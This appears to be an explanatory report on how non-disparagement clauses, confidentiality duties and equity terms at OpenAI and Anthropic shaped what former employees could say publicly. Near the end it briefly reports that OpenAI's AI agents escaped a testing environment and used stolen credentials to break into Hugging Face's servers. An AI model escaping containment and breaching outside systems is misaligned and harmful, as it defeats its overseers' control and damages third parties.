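# Non-disparagement agreements and forfeited equity: what they do to the testimony of AI company employees

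## Equity pay and exit agreements at AI companies

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which someone promises not to make negative statements about a company, even true ones. Companies usually ask for one when an employee leaves, and usually pay for it. The agreements became controversial in AI in May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned, likely worth millions of dollars, unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Within a week, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

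### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but they can't see how many people worked on making it safe, how much computing power those people got, or what managers decided when a test went badly shortly before launch. A company's public statements about safety are hard to judge without these facts, which are found in internal documents and the memories of staff.

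In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out that AI developers themselves disclose most of the public information about their practices, whether by choice, by industry custom or because a rule requires it. They call the most influential developers "extremely opaque" on critical topics, citing the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for information about their models' risks, 31% for what they did to reduce those risks, and 15% for what happened once the models were in use. These scores are two years old and rest on reports that the developers themselves submitted. They also measure disclosure, so a company could score well with a full but flattering account.

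Outside evaluators provide some of the missing information, but the public often cannot tell how long an evaluator had with a model before release, who paid for the work, or whether a contract limited what the evaluator could publish. Bommasani and colleagues also note that companies' terms of service often forbid independent safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing access to the model.

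Employees are often the only people who can be asked about an AI company's staffing, computing power and internal decisions. They are imperfect witnesses, because an engineer sees only part of a large company and some employees leave with a grudge. The law also protects them unevenly. Many whistleblower statutes protect people who report violations of law, but as Bommasani and colleagues observe, a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have done something risky without breaking any law. An employee who wants to talk about such a release has to consider what she has signed and what she stands to lose.

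### How equity pay works

Most of what many AI employees stand to lose is equity, meaning shares or similar units whose value moves with the company's. OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based pay in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025).

When an AI company hires someone, it grants her a number of equity units, which she does not own until they vest. They vest as she stays at the company, commonly over four years. At most technology start-ups, nothing vests in the first twelve months, and then a quarter of the grant vests at once. People in the industry call this first vesting date the "cliff". *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, published by Carta, a firm that manages share records for start-ups, describes the one-year wait as a decades-old way of keeping staff.

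An employee's equity units are vested once she has earned them by working for the set time. Until then, the units the company has promised her are unvested, and she normally loses them if she leaves.

Nusca reported that OpenAI cut the wait before new employees' equity starts to vest from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, so that they could take risks without fearing dismissal before any of it had vested. An employee who quits after five months now leaves with some vested equity. That probably makes it financially easier for a would-be critic to quit, but it also gives the company something to threaten in an exit agreement.

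Until it restructured in October 2025, OpenAI gave staff profit participation units instead of ordinary stock or options. Victor and Woo describe these units as essentially rights to the company's future profits in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. Since the restructuring, everyone with equity in the company has owned the same type of traditional stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

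Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, receives 4,000 units that vest over four years. Each is worth $100 at the time of the grant, for a total of $400,000. On her first anniversary 1,000 units vest, and another 250 vest every three months after that. At the end of her second year she has 2,000 vested units and 2,000 unvested ones. A unit is now worth $300, so each half is worth $600,000.

If Ruth resigns that day, she loses the unvested half, which is a large but ordinary cost. She would lose it whether she left to join a rival, look after a parent or write a book attacking the company, and keeping quiet afterwards would not get it back. Unvested equity gives her a reason to stay and, while she stays, to avoid being dismissed.

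An employee who leaves normally keeps the vested half of her equity, so it gives her no reason to stay silent except the one any shareholder has, which is to avoid lowering the share price. If the company keeps some power over that equity, she has a further reason to stay silent. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". One lawyer's comment to the press can't show how common such threats are, but it fits the usual meaning of "vested".

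### Turning equity into cash

Ruth can't easily turn her $600,000 in shares into cash. Her company is private, so she can't sell them on a stock exchange, and Carta's *A founder's guide to the tender offer* notes that employees of private companies get few chances to sell. She also can't freely offer her shares to the public, because US securities law lets holders sell "restricted" shares publicly only after registering them or under an exemption, as Cooley's *Shares eligible for future sale* explains.

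She is waiting for a tender offer, an organised sale in which holders of a private company's equity may turn some of it into cash. The buyer is either the company or a group of outside investors. According to Morgan Stanley's *Helping Employees Navigate Some Financial Implications of a Tender Offer*, the price is usually fixed in advance, holders typically have 20 business days to decide, and the company sets the rules on who may take part.

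Employees can face tight limits on selling their equity. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 the investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI equity at $210 a share. About 400 current and former employees qualified, all of whom had to have received their units more than two years earlier. Each could sell at most $10 million worth, and if holders offered more than SoftBank wanted to buy, current employees would get preference over former ones.

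Figures from the law firm Gunderson Dettmer suggest that partial sales are normal in the wider market. In the median tender offer, current staff can sell 20% of their vested holdings and former staff 28%. On those terms, Ruth could sell $120,000 of her $600,000 if she stayed, or $168,000 if she had left and the company let former staff take part. She would have to hold the rest until the next sale.

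OpenAI employee share sales have grown since SoftBank's offer. Current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 at a company valuation of $500 billion, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*. In August 2026, OpenAI bought about $7 billion more from them at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

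A private company therefore has a second form of leverage over former employees, besides cancelling their vested equity. If it can exclude them from tender offers, they may own valuable shares for years without being able to sell any.

A stock-market listing gradually loosens a company's hold over its employees' equity. In February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was planning an employee tender offer at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Its shares began public trading that November. The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reported that, before the listing, the company had considered making rank-and-file employees sell only through trading plans fixed in advance. Many newly listed companies also impose a lock-up, a period in which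 insiders may not sell. OpenAI is still private and has delayed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), so tender offers still matter a great deal to its current and former staff.

### Three promises a leaver may meet

A general release is a contract in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer, such as claims for discrimination or wrongful dismissal. Companies usually offer it at the end of the job, often during layoffs, although senior executives may negotiate their severance terms when they are hired. The employee gets severance pay, and the company gets some assurance that she will not sue. A release on its own restricts only lawsuits, so someone who has signed nothing else can still criticise the company. OpenAI's release also banned criticism. That combination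 is fairly common, but the penalty for refusing to sign was unusual, because the employee could lose equity that had already vested.

US law limits severance agreements in which employees release their employer from discrimination claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, explains the limits to employees in its *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*. The employer must give "consideration", meaning something of value to which the employee is not already entitled, such as a lump sum worth a percentage of her salary, but not pay for holiday she has already earned. If the release covers claims of age discrimination, which the law reserves for workers of 40 and over, she must have at least 21 days to consider the offer and seven more to change her mind. No release can stop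 her from filing a discrimination charge with the EEOC or giving evidence in one of its investigations.

The rule on consideration is hard to apply to vested equity. Ruth's 2,000 vested units look more like earned holiday pay than severance, since she has already done the work for them. If her company hands them over only in return for a signature, she can argue that it is offering her something she already owns. It is less certain that a court would agree, because the answer could depend on the terms of the original grant, and the EEOC wrote its guidance about discrimination claims, not promises to stay silent.

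The second promise is a confidentiality duty, which bars employees from revealing a company's non-public information, whether or not it is favorable to the company. Employees normally accept this duty when they are hired, as a condition of the job, and it continues after they leave. Bloomberg described such terms as standard practice at many technology companies. A company that spends billions on a model does not want a departing engineer to take the method to a competitor, and the public also has an interest in keeping some security details private.

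Employees who sign a non-disparagement agreement usually do so when they leave a company. The agreement is often a clause in the same document as the general release, covered by the same severance payment. Some agreements are mutual, which means the company also promises not to disparage the employee. It is not unusual for a company to pay for a departing employee's silence. According to Bloomberg's unnamed source, some OpenAI employees objected to the tie between the promise and their shares.

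A statement can breach a confidentiality agreement, a non-disparagement agreement, or both. If an employee says publicly that she has lost confidence in the company's management, she reveals no secret, so only a non-disparagement agreement would forbid it. If she says that an unreleased model did very well in its safety tests, she praises the company but breaches confidentiality. If she says that the safety team received half the computing power that managers had promised it, and neither figure was public, she has probably breached both agreements. Much of the testimony that outsiders most want both criticizes the company and reveals confidential information.

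### The two questions

Suppose Ruth leaves because she believes her company skipped safety tests, and the company will let her keep her $600,000 only if she promises not to criticise it. Some AI researchers have faced a similar choice, and a few have risked losing the money.

A non-disparagement promise covers true statements as well as false ones, so it could easily keep a well-founded warning from the public. It could also silence people who have little more than a grievance. When former employees say nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether they are quiet to keep their equity, because of some other duty or fear, or because they have no complaint.

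If Ruth gives up the money and speaks, her sacrifice is some evidence that she means what she says, since few people would give up $600,000 to spread a story they knew to be false. It is less clear that the sacrifice has any bearing on whether she is right about the tests.

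## What OpenAI's exit papers said and how the company withdrew them

OpenAI's power over departing employees came from three documents. The oldest set the rules for their equity and already applied when they resigned. OpenAI then sent them a letter and asked them to sign a General Release. Only the General Release banned criticism of the company, but the equity rules and the letter gave departing employees a strong reason to sign it.

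Piper (2024) first described the terms on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Vox published the documents five days later.

### The equity agreement

Before the restructuring of October 2025, OpenAI employees held their units through a group of holding companies called Aestas. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (10 April 2023), an employee who left had 60 days to give the company a general release of legal claims. If she did not, she would lose all her units, including the vested ones. The cancellation would be backdated to the day she left, so she would also have to return any money Aestas had paid her on the units since then.

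This clause would have alarmed few new employees, because a general release normally restricts only lawsuits. However, the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could decide what else went into it. The agreement exempted only three things from the release: a departing employee's right to have certain legal costs covered, her right to some overdue payments, and her claims about anything that happened after she left. None of these exemptions protected her freedom to speak. She could still have argued that a promise not to criticise someone is not part of a "release of claims", but her equity would have been at stake.

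OpenAI had other powers over a former employee's units. It could buy them back at any time at fair market value, which would give her cash, but she would miss any later growth. She could not transfer them without the company's consent. To sell them, she had to wait for a tender offer, and the OpenAI company that managed Aestas decided who could take part, how many units they could sell and at what price.

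The harshest clause let the company cancel vested units "at the sole and absolute discretion of the Company" after removing their owner on certain grounds. One of these was a good-faith finding that her continued membership would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests, a phrase that could plausibly cover a prominent critic. Removing someone because her employment had ended did not trigger the clause, so it did not apply to everyone who left. It is unclear whether OpenAI could have used the clause years later against someone it had already treated as withdrawn from Aestas on her last day at work.

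### The letter and the General Release

The papers that OpenAI (2024) prepared for one unnamed departing employee begin with a letter confirming her resignation. Most of it is routine. She must return her laptop and key card and file any unpaid expenses, and her health insurance will end on the last day of the month. Among these items, the company tells her that if she has vested units, she must sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them, but the letter doesn't mention criticism.

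The General Release is much longer. Under its first section, the employee gets no severance pay for signing and only keeps the units that have already vested.

In return, the employee waives every legal claim arising from her job that the law allows her to waive, including claims of retaliation and whistleblowing and claims she does not yet know about. She may still report the company to a government agency and help with an investigation, but she gives up any money she might receive as a result.

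The ban on criticism comes in section 14 of 25. The employee agrees not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone else in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The ban also covers statements about the company's directors, officers, employees and investors. It has no exception for true statements, and because it has no end date, it would have lasted for the rest of her life. OpenAI did not promise in return to refrain from disparaging her.

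There were exceptions. She could obey a court order, for example, and she kept her rights under the federal law that protects workers who act together over their pay and conditions. The words "reasonably calculated" might also have allowed her some criticism. A former employee who calmly described a safety problem to a legislator could argue that she was trying to protect the public, not hurt the company. But an arbitrator might have disagreed, and few people would want to risk their savings on how one phrase was interpreted.

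The same section forbade her to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and current or prospective employees. Read broadly, that could cover privately warning a friend who was considering a job there.

A separate clause required her to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". She could show them to her lawyer, her accountant, her tax adviser and her immediate family, but if her husband told her brother-in-law about them, she was liable. Piper reported that a former employee would break the agreement even by acknowledging that it existed. The wording in the published copy is a little narrower, covering the agreement's "terms and monetary settlement amount". In practice, explaining why she could not discuss OpenAI would probably have meant revealing one of the terms.

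The release also restated her confidentiality duty very broadly. Its examples of confidential information include trade secrets and computer programs, but also "policies", "staffing" and "practices". Those words would cover nonpublic information about how many people worked on safety and whether managers followed the company's own testing rules.

If OpenAI proved that she had broken the agreement, it was entitled to damages, its legal fees and the return of anything she had received for signing, including equity. Most disputes would go to a private arbitrator in San Francisco. The two sides would split the cost of arbitration, and the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees.

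### What this would have meant for Ruth

Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, worked for a company that used these papers. She resigns with 2,000 vested units worth $600,000, believing that her managers skipped safety tests. The General Release becomes void if she doesn't sign it within seven days, although the letter appears to give her 60 days to decide. If she misses the seven-day deadline, she can't meet the 60-day one unless the company sends her another release.

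She would probably like to know what other people did. She is free to ask, because she has not signed anything yet, but only former colleagues who refused to sign can answer, since the secrecy clause binds the rest.

If she signs, she keeps her $600,000 in units but receives nothing new, and the agreement continues to restrict her. Suppose that five years later each unit has risen from $300 to $900, and she tells a journalist about the tests. She would then stand to lose $1.8 million, plus legal fees, for revealing the same facts.

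If she refuses, she loses the units but can criticise the company. She still can't reveal what she knows about the tests, because her confidentiality duty applies whether or not she signs the release. By giving up $600,000, she would be free to say that she has lost confidence in the company's leaders, discuss facts that are already public, and explain in fairly general terms why she left. I suspect many people would find that a poor bargain even if they were quite worried about safety.

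An employee who resigned before any of her equity had vested had no vested units to lose, so she could refuse to sign much more easily. The pressure to sign was greatest on people who had been at OpenAI longest and owned the most equity, and they were also likely to know the most.

### How OpenAI pressed people to sign

The documents Vox reported on included emails as well as contracts. In two cases, the exit papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a representative replied that OpenAI needed the signature within seven days. When another employee asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that failing to sign "could impact your equity" and added that the company was "just doing things by the book".

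A week is little time to find an employment lawyer and have her review a contract worth millions of dollars. It was also less than the 21 days that federal law requires for employees aged 40 and over when a release covers age discrimination claims, as the General Release did. OpenAI may have used a different form for older employees, and the published emails do not include the ages of these two employees.

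Most departing employees signed. One did not sign, hired a lawyer and challenged the terms. OpenAI then gave him new papers that no longer relied on cancelling his units. Instead, the company warned him that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or other chances to sell that it arranged.

This threat seemed smaller because he would still own the units, but tender offers were his only practical way to sell them. If Ruth were shut out in the same way, she would have to wait, possibly for many years, for a stock-market listing, a takeover or the company to change its mind.

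The threat also had an advantage for OpenAI, because the company could exclude someone from every sale and still truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It is not known who approved the new wording or how many people received it.

### Who signed the documents

OpenAI's head of human resources, Diane Yoon, and its general counsel, Jason Kwon, signed the exit letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the General Release for the company.

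Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed the 2023 equity agreement three times, once for the company that managed Aestas and twice on behalf of its members, using a power of attorney. So the members did not each sign the rules that governed their units.

On 18 May 2024, the day after Piper's first article, Altman posted an apology. He acknowledged that the exit papers had included a provision about cancelling equity and, as Gizmodo reported, wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. He also said the company was already changing the papers. Four days later, Vox published the agreement with his signature on it.

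The signature does not prove that Altman lied. Chief executives sign many long contracts prepared by lawyers, and the rule on cancelling vested units is on page 51 of this one. He may well have never read it, or read it and forgotten. He may also have known that departing employees had to release their legal claims without knowing that the release banned criticism, since the published pages of the 2023 agreement contain no such ban. But his apology was specifically about cancelling equity, and he had signed a document that let the company do that, so at best he had approved a severe penalty for his employees without finding out what it was.

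Kwon's account is harder to assess. In a message to staff that later leaked, he wrote that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that "the team did catch this" about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted. Yet the exit letter he signed plainly stated the 60-day rule. The published copy gives only the year, 2024, so it is unclear whether he signed it before or after his team noticed the problem.

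If the team noticed in April, OpenAI had several weeks to tell former employees that their equity was safe. It may have been working on new paperwork, as Altman said. But it didn't send them a general message until the old paperwork was in the news, and its representatives were still pressing people to sign that spring.

### Todor Markov's declaration

Almost a year later, in April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's plan to restructure (Goldman, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, made the most direct accusation against Altman. In a three-page declaration, he called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements and how far he was involved.

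Markov's argument relied on a staff meeting he described in the declaration. Futurism reported that Altman told staff at the meeting he hadn't known about the clause, shortly before Vox published the papers with Altman's signature. Markov concluded that Altman was probably misleading staff about other things, including the company's commitment to its founding charter.

Markov was working at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, when he made the declaration, which gives a reader some reason for caution. But he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. He therefore testified against his own financial interest, at least as far as the lawsuit was concerned.

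I would trust Markov on what Altman told the meeting more than on what Altman knew. Markov could remember what Altman said, but like everyone else outside Altman's circle, he had to infer what Altman knew from a signature. OpenAI's reply to Goldman was about the restructuring. The company promised that its nonprofit arm would remain and pointed out that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, but it did not directly address the claim that Altman had lied.

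The court never settled what Altman knew about the exit papers either. The judge refused to accept the former employees' brief, saying it contained factual assertions and would not help her with the legal questions before her. In May 2026 a jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), but that verdict has no bearing on what Altman knew.

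### How the company backed down

OpenAI withdrew the terms in stages over less than a week. In his apology of 18 May, Altman promised that the company would not take back vested equity from people who refused to sign. This dealt with the threat to people who were still deciding, but those who had already signed were still barred from criticising the company. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) that they could get relief only by contacting Altman privately. A former employee who feared the company would therefore have had to tell its chief executive that she wanted to be free to criticise it.

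On 22 May, after the documents came out, OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and would release former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It sent a memo to former employees the next day and also told current staff.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements* quotes the memo from a CNBC report. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that the recipient "may have been informed" that she had to sign a release with a non-disparagement clause to keep her vested units. This wording was mild, since an earlier letter had told people they were "required" to sign. OpenAI states that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the recipient had signed. It also promises not to enforce any other non-disparagement terms, or promises not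 to recruit its staff, that she might have agreed to.

The exception for mutual agreements has some logic, because someone who negotiated one got a promise in return and might not want OpenAI to be free to attack her. But a mutual agreement silences a critic just as well as a one-sided one does, and the people with enough bargaining power to get one were probably senior. OpenAI did not name them. Bloomberg reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees, so outsiders still couldn't be sure that a silent former executive was free to speak.

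The announcement left confidentiality duties in place. A former employee who had signed the standard General Release could now call OpenAI reckless, but she could not support that claim with unpublished figures on safety staffing.

In a statement that Quartz reprinted, OpenAI also said it had never taken away vested equity, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". If this is right, the company had not applied its own rules, under which anyone who missed the 60-day deadline was supposed to lose everything. The people who refused to sign turned out to have kept their units, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, was among those who expected to lose them when they refused.

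OpenAI's statement that it had not cancelled any units is much weaker evidence that the policy was harmless. Most departing employees signed, so OpenAI had no reason to carry out its threat to cancel their units, and they had no way of knowing that the company would have let them keep the units if they refused. The statement also covers only cancellation, so it leaves open whether OpenAI ever kept someone out of a tender offer for refusing to sign.

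### OpenAI's terms since then

When Vox asked about tender offers in May 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. The reply was about price, and the spokesperson did not promise that everyone could take part. In the SoftBank sale that December, current employees had priority over former ones.

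Former employees have since continued to take part in these sales. Access matters a great deal because the amounts are now so large. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the total that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out by June 2026 at $14 billion. The continued participation doesn't rule out that OpenAI quietly excluded a few individuals, but it shows that the company has not shut out former employees as a group.

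OpenAI probably has little direct use for the 2023 agreement now, because its employees have held ordinary stock since the restructuring. The leaked papers can't show what conditions came with that stock. An employee would have to read her own documents, ideally before she resigns, to find out whether OpenAI could still buy back her shares or keep her out of a sale.

A March 2026 version of OpenAI's arbitration agreement for job applicants requires employment claims, including claims about whistleblowing, to go to private arbitration. Applicants remain free to report the company to law enforcement and to federal agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. This is of limited use to someone who thinks a legal product launch was dangerous, since there may be no agency responsible for acting on her report.

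In the most serious recent dispute, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. They told NPR that the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The researchers also warned that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI defended the decision and accused them of a "breach of trust" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

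Both accounts could be true. Someone can be outspoken and also mishandle confidential information, and a company can enforce a rule more eagerly against people it finds annoying. To tell what happened, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, with whom, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases, and OpenAI holds most of that information. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI no longer needs a ban on criticism to have that power, as long as it can dismiss people for breaking confidentiality and is the first to judge whether they did.

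## Criticism bans, confidentiality duties and informal pressure compared

After OpenAI dropped its criticism ban in May 2024, its former employees still had confidentiality duties, and many still worked in a field where the big AI companies have a lot of influence. How much the change freed them to speak depends on what they wanted to say.

### Four things Ruth might say

Suppose Ruth signed papers like OpenAI's when she left. She is now considering telling the public that the safety team got less computing power than managers promised, or that she no longer trusts the leadership. She could also criticise one of the company's published safety reports or take her concerns to a regulator.

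| What Ruth might do | Does a criticism ban stop her? | Does a confidentiality duty stop her? | Does informal pressure apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the shortfall in computing power | Probably | Yes, unless the figures are public | Yes |
| Say she has lost trust in the leadership | Yes | No, if she gives no inside details | Yes |
| Criticise a published safety report | Probably, if she is harsh | No, if she relies only on public facts | Yes, but less if she is polite |
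| Report the company to a regulator | Not under OpenAI's release | Usually not, if she reports a possible crime | Less, if the regulator protects her name |

Two promises forbid the statement about computing power, so Ruth would still have to keep quiet if the company cancelled only one of them. In 2023, for example, OpenAI publicly promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Anyone could repeat that promise, but the amount the team received was internal information, so lifting the ban on criticism did not free the team's former members to publish it.

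Without the ban, Ruth can say she has lost trust in her old managers. A journalist will ask why, and a full answer would probably include something confidential. People who know Ruth may believe her without that answer, but everyone else has only her opinion.

Comments on a published report are harder to sort. Ruth can safely say the tests were too easy or the conclusions don't follow from the results. If she says the company left out a worse result, she reveals that the result exists. Outsiders would want her opinion mainly because she knows what the report leaves out, which she can't tell them.

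A regulator could hear all of this in private, but the public might learn nothing unless the agency acted.

### What former staff said once the ban was gone

In June 2024, about two weeks after OpenAI began releasing people from its ban on criticism, eleven of its current and former employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about AI risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for accusing the company of recklessness without offering many details.

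One would expect this vagueness if confidentiality were the main obstacle, but the signatories may have had other reasons for it. They were asking for a general right to warn the public, and a dispute over one incident could have distracted from that request. Some still worked at OpenAI and could have lost their jobs. A few may also have been worried about the company's direction without having a particular scandal to report.

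Employees have been more willing to share general opinions. Huo reported that in July 2026 over a thousand staff at leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed a public letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Signing revealed no secrets, and it was safer than accusing one's own employer because the letter was about the whole industry and each signatory was one of many.

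Confidentiality duties don't stop every disclosure either. In September 2026 The Information published an article, apparently based on leaked details, about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that had raised security concerns. An anonymous leak can make a fact public, but readers can't ask the source how she knows it or whether she has a grudge.

Some former employees were unsure whether they could mention their release from the ban. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that over 500 people might have signed the agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported being released. One man who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 wrote in the comments that the company had released him from the ban but not from his promise to keep the ban's existence secret. He asked human resources for permission to talk about it, and got it. OpenAI told another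 former employee, in a more broadly worded email, that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, so the problem may not have affected everyone.

### Anthropic's criticism bans

Anthropic had also used criticism bans, but without threatening vested equity. In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. He said he knew this from private information he couldn't share.

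Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in July that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity and that no one had risked losing equity by criticising it. But it had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed that the reply was Anthropic's official position.

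An employee who declined Anthropic's severance terms would give up the extra money but keep the equity she had earned. A start-up founder in the same discussion reported that he had been given two severance templates, one from a leading investor and one from a law firm, and that both contained a criticism ban and a secrecy clause. Two templates are a small sample, but they make it plausible that Anthropic's lawyers used standard wording. That would make the terms less sinister, but they would still restrict a former employee just as much.

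The angriest part of the exchange was about secrecy. McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka called this "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew of plainly forbade people to mention the ban on criticism. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who had signed one when he left Anthropic in mid-2022, confirmed that his was very explicit about this. He added that McCandlish might not have known about it.

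McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was "not claiming" that it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. Habryka asked for a plainer admission, but this was close to one. The word "unclear" may have fairly described some agreements, but it was misleading about Nanda's. A reader of the first reply would probably have concluded that Anthropic had never told anyone to keep a ban on criticism secret.

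Anthropic's release was also narrower than it first sounded. The company let everyone disclose that they had signed, and promised not to enforce the bans against people who raised safety concerns. It said it would still honour its other obligations, such as those in mutual agreements. When Nanda asked whether it would still enforce the bans on other subjects, Anthropic released him from his whole agreement, but he noted that its position on other former employees remained unclear. That uncertainty matters because safety is hard to separate from other subjects. If a former employee says an executive misled staff about a business deal, the company could argue that this is not about safety, while she might think an executive who misleads staff is a safety problem.

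Nanda did not think Anthropic had behaved especially badly, but the company's timing was poor. It began removing the terms two weeks after the OpenAI story broke, when many people were asking what other AI companies did, and told the public only after Habryka had accused it.

### Beth Barnes's account

The best first-hand evidence on how these restraints compare is a comment by Beth Barnes on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Barnes had worked at OpenAI and in 2024 was head of research at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

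When Barnes left OpenAI, she signed its general release, which banned criticism of the company. She recalled assuming that the release couldn't possibly let OpenAI sue her for saying something true and reasonable. In 2023 she sold all her OpenAI equity to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest with METR's work. She was "pretty sure" it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take the equity back or stop her from selling it. As far as she could remember, fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions.

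She thought the agreement had probably still affected her somewhat. She wanted to be known for keeping promises she had signed, partly so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. In 2024 OpenAI told her by email that it would release her from the criticism ban and a promise not to recruit its staff, but not from the rest of the agreement. She wasn't sure the email had any legal force, because the agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides.

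Barnes also wrote that many researchers, including her, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a few trusted people. She named confidentiality first among the three forces she considered the biggest, because it covered anything a person had observed inside a company. She pointed out that a criticism ban made a difference only to criticism based on public information.

The second was the companies' informal power. A company might become less willing to work with a critic on research, or enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against her. It might fire her former colleagues, make their lives harder, or lie to its staff about her conduct. None of this requires a contract, and a critic would struggle to prove it, since companies often turn down research projects for ordinary reasons.

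The third was that many researchers want to be neutral experts, not campaigners. Another commenter similarly said that people who evaluate AI models or work on AI policy usually avoid attacking particular companies so as not to seem partisan. Some of that reticence is healthy, because an evaluator who constantly denounced one company would struggle to convince anyone that her tests of its models were fair.

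Barnes's account is valuable because she had signed the agreement and had little reason to play down the companies' informal power. METR needed their cooperation, so it would have been more convenient for her to blame a contract that OpenAI had already disowned.

But she was unusual in ways that may have affected her ranking. She didn't know about the threat to her equity, so it couldn't have frightened her. She had also made a legally binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80% of that equity, so she had much less to lose than a colleague with the same number of units. An employee who received one of OpenAI's warning emails in 2024 and had most of her savings in the company's units might well have put money first. Someone whose next job was outside AI would have had less to fear from the companies' displeasure. Her ranking is probably a good guide to people who stay in AI safety research, but less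 so to those who leave the field.

Barnes thought AI companies should drop criticism bans and clearly protect employees who raise safety concerns, even when doing so means disclosing confidential information. She also liked a proposal to let employees anonymously attach corrections to a company's most important public promises. Such a correction could reveal a shortfall in computing power without exposing whoever reported it.

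### The October 2026 dismissals

Companies have the most power over people who still work for them. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, is mostly about how much control a company should have over its employees' conversations with outsiders.

The dispute grew out of a hack that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the hack. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

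News of the dismissals broke on 1 October. A spokesperson said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

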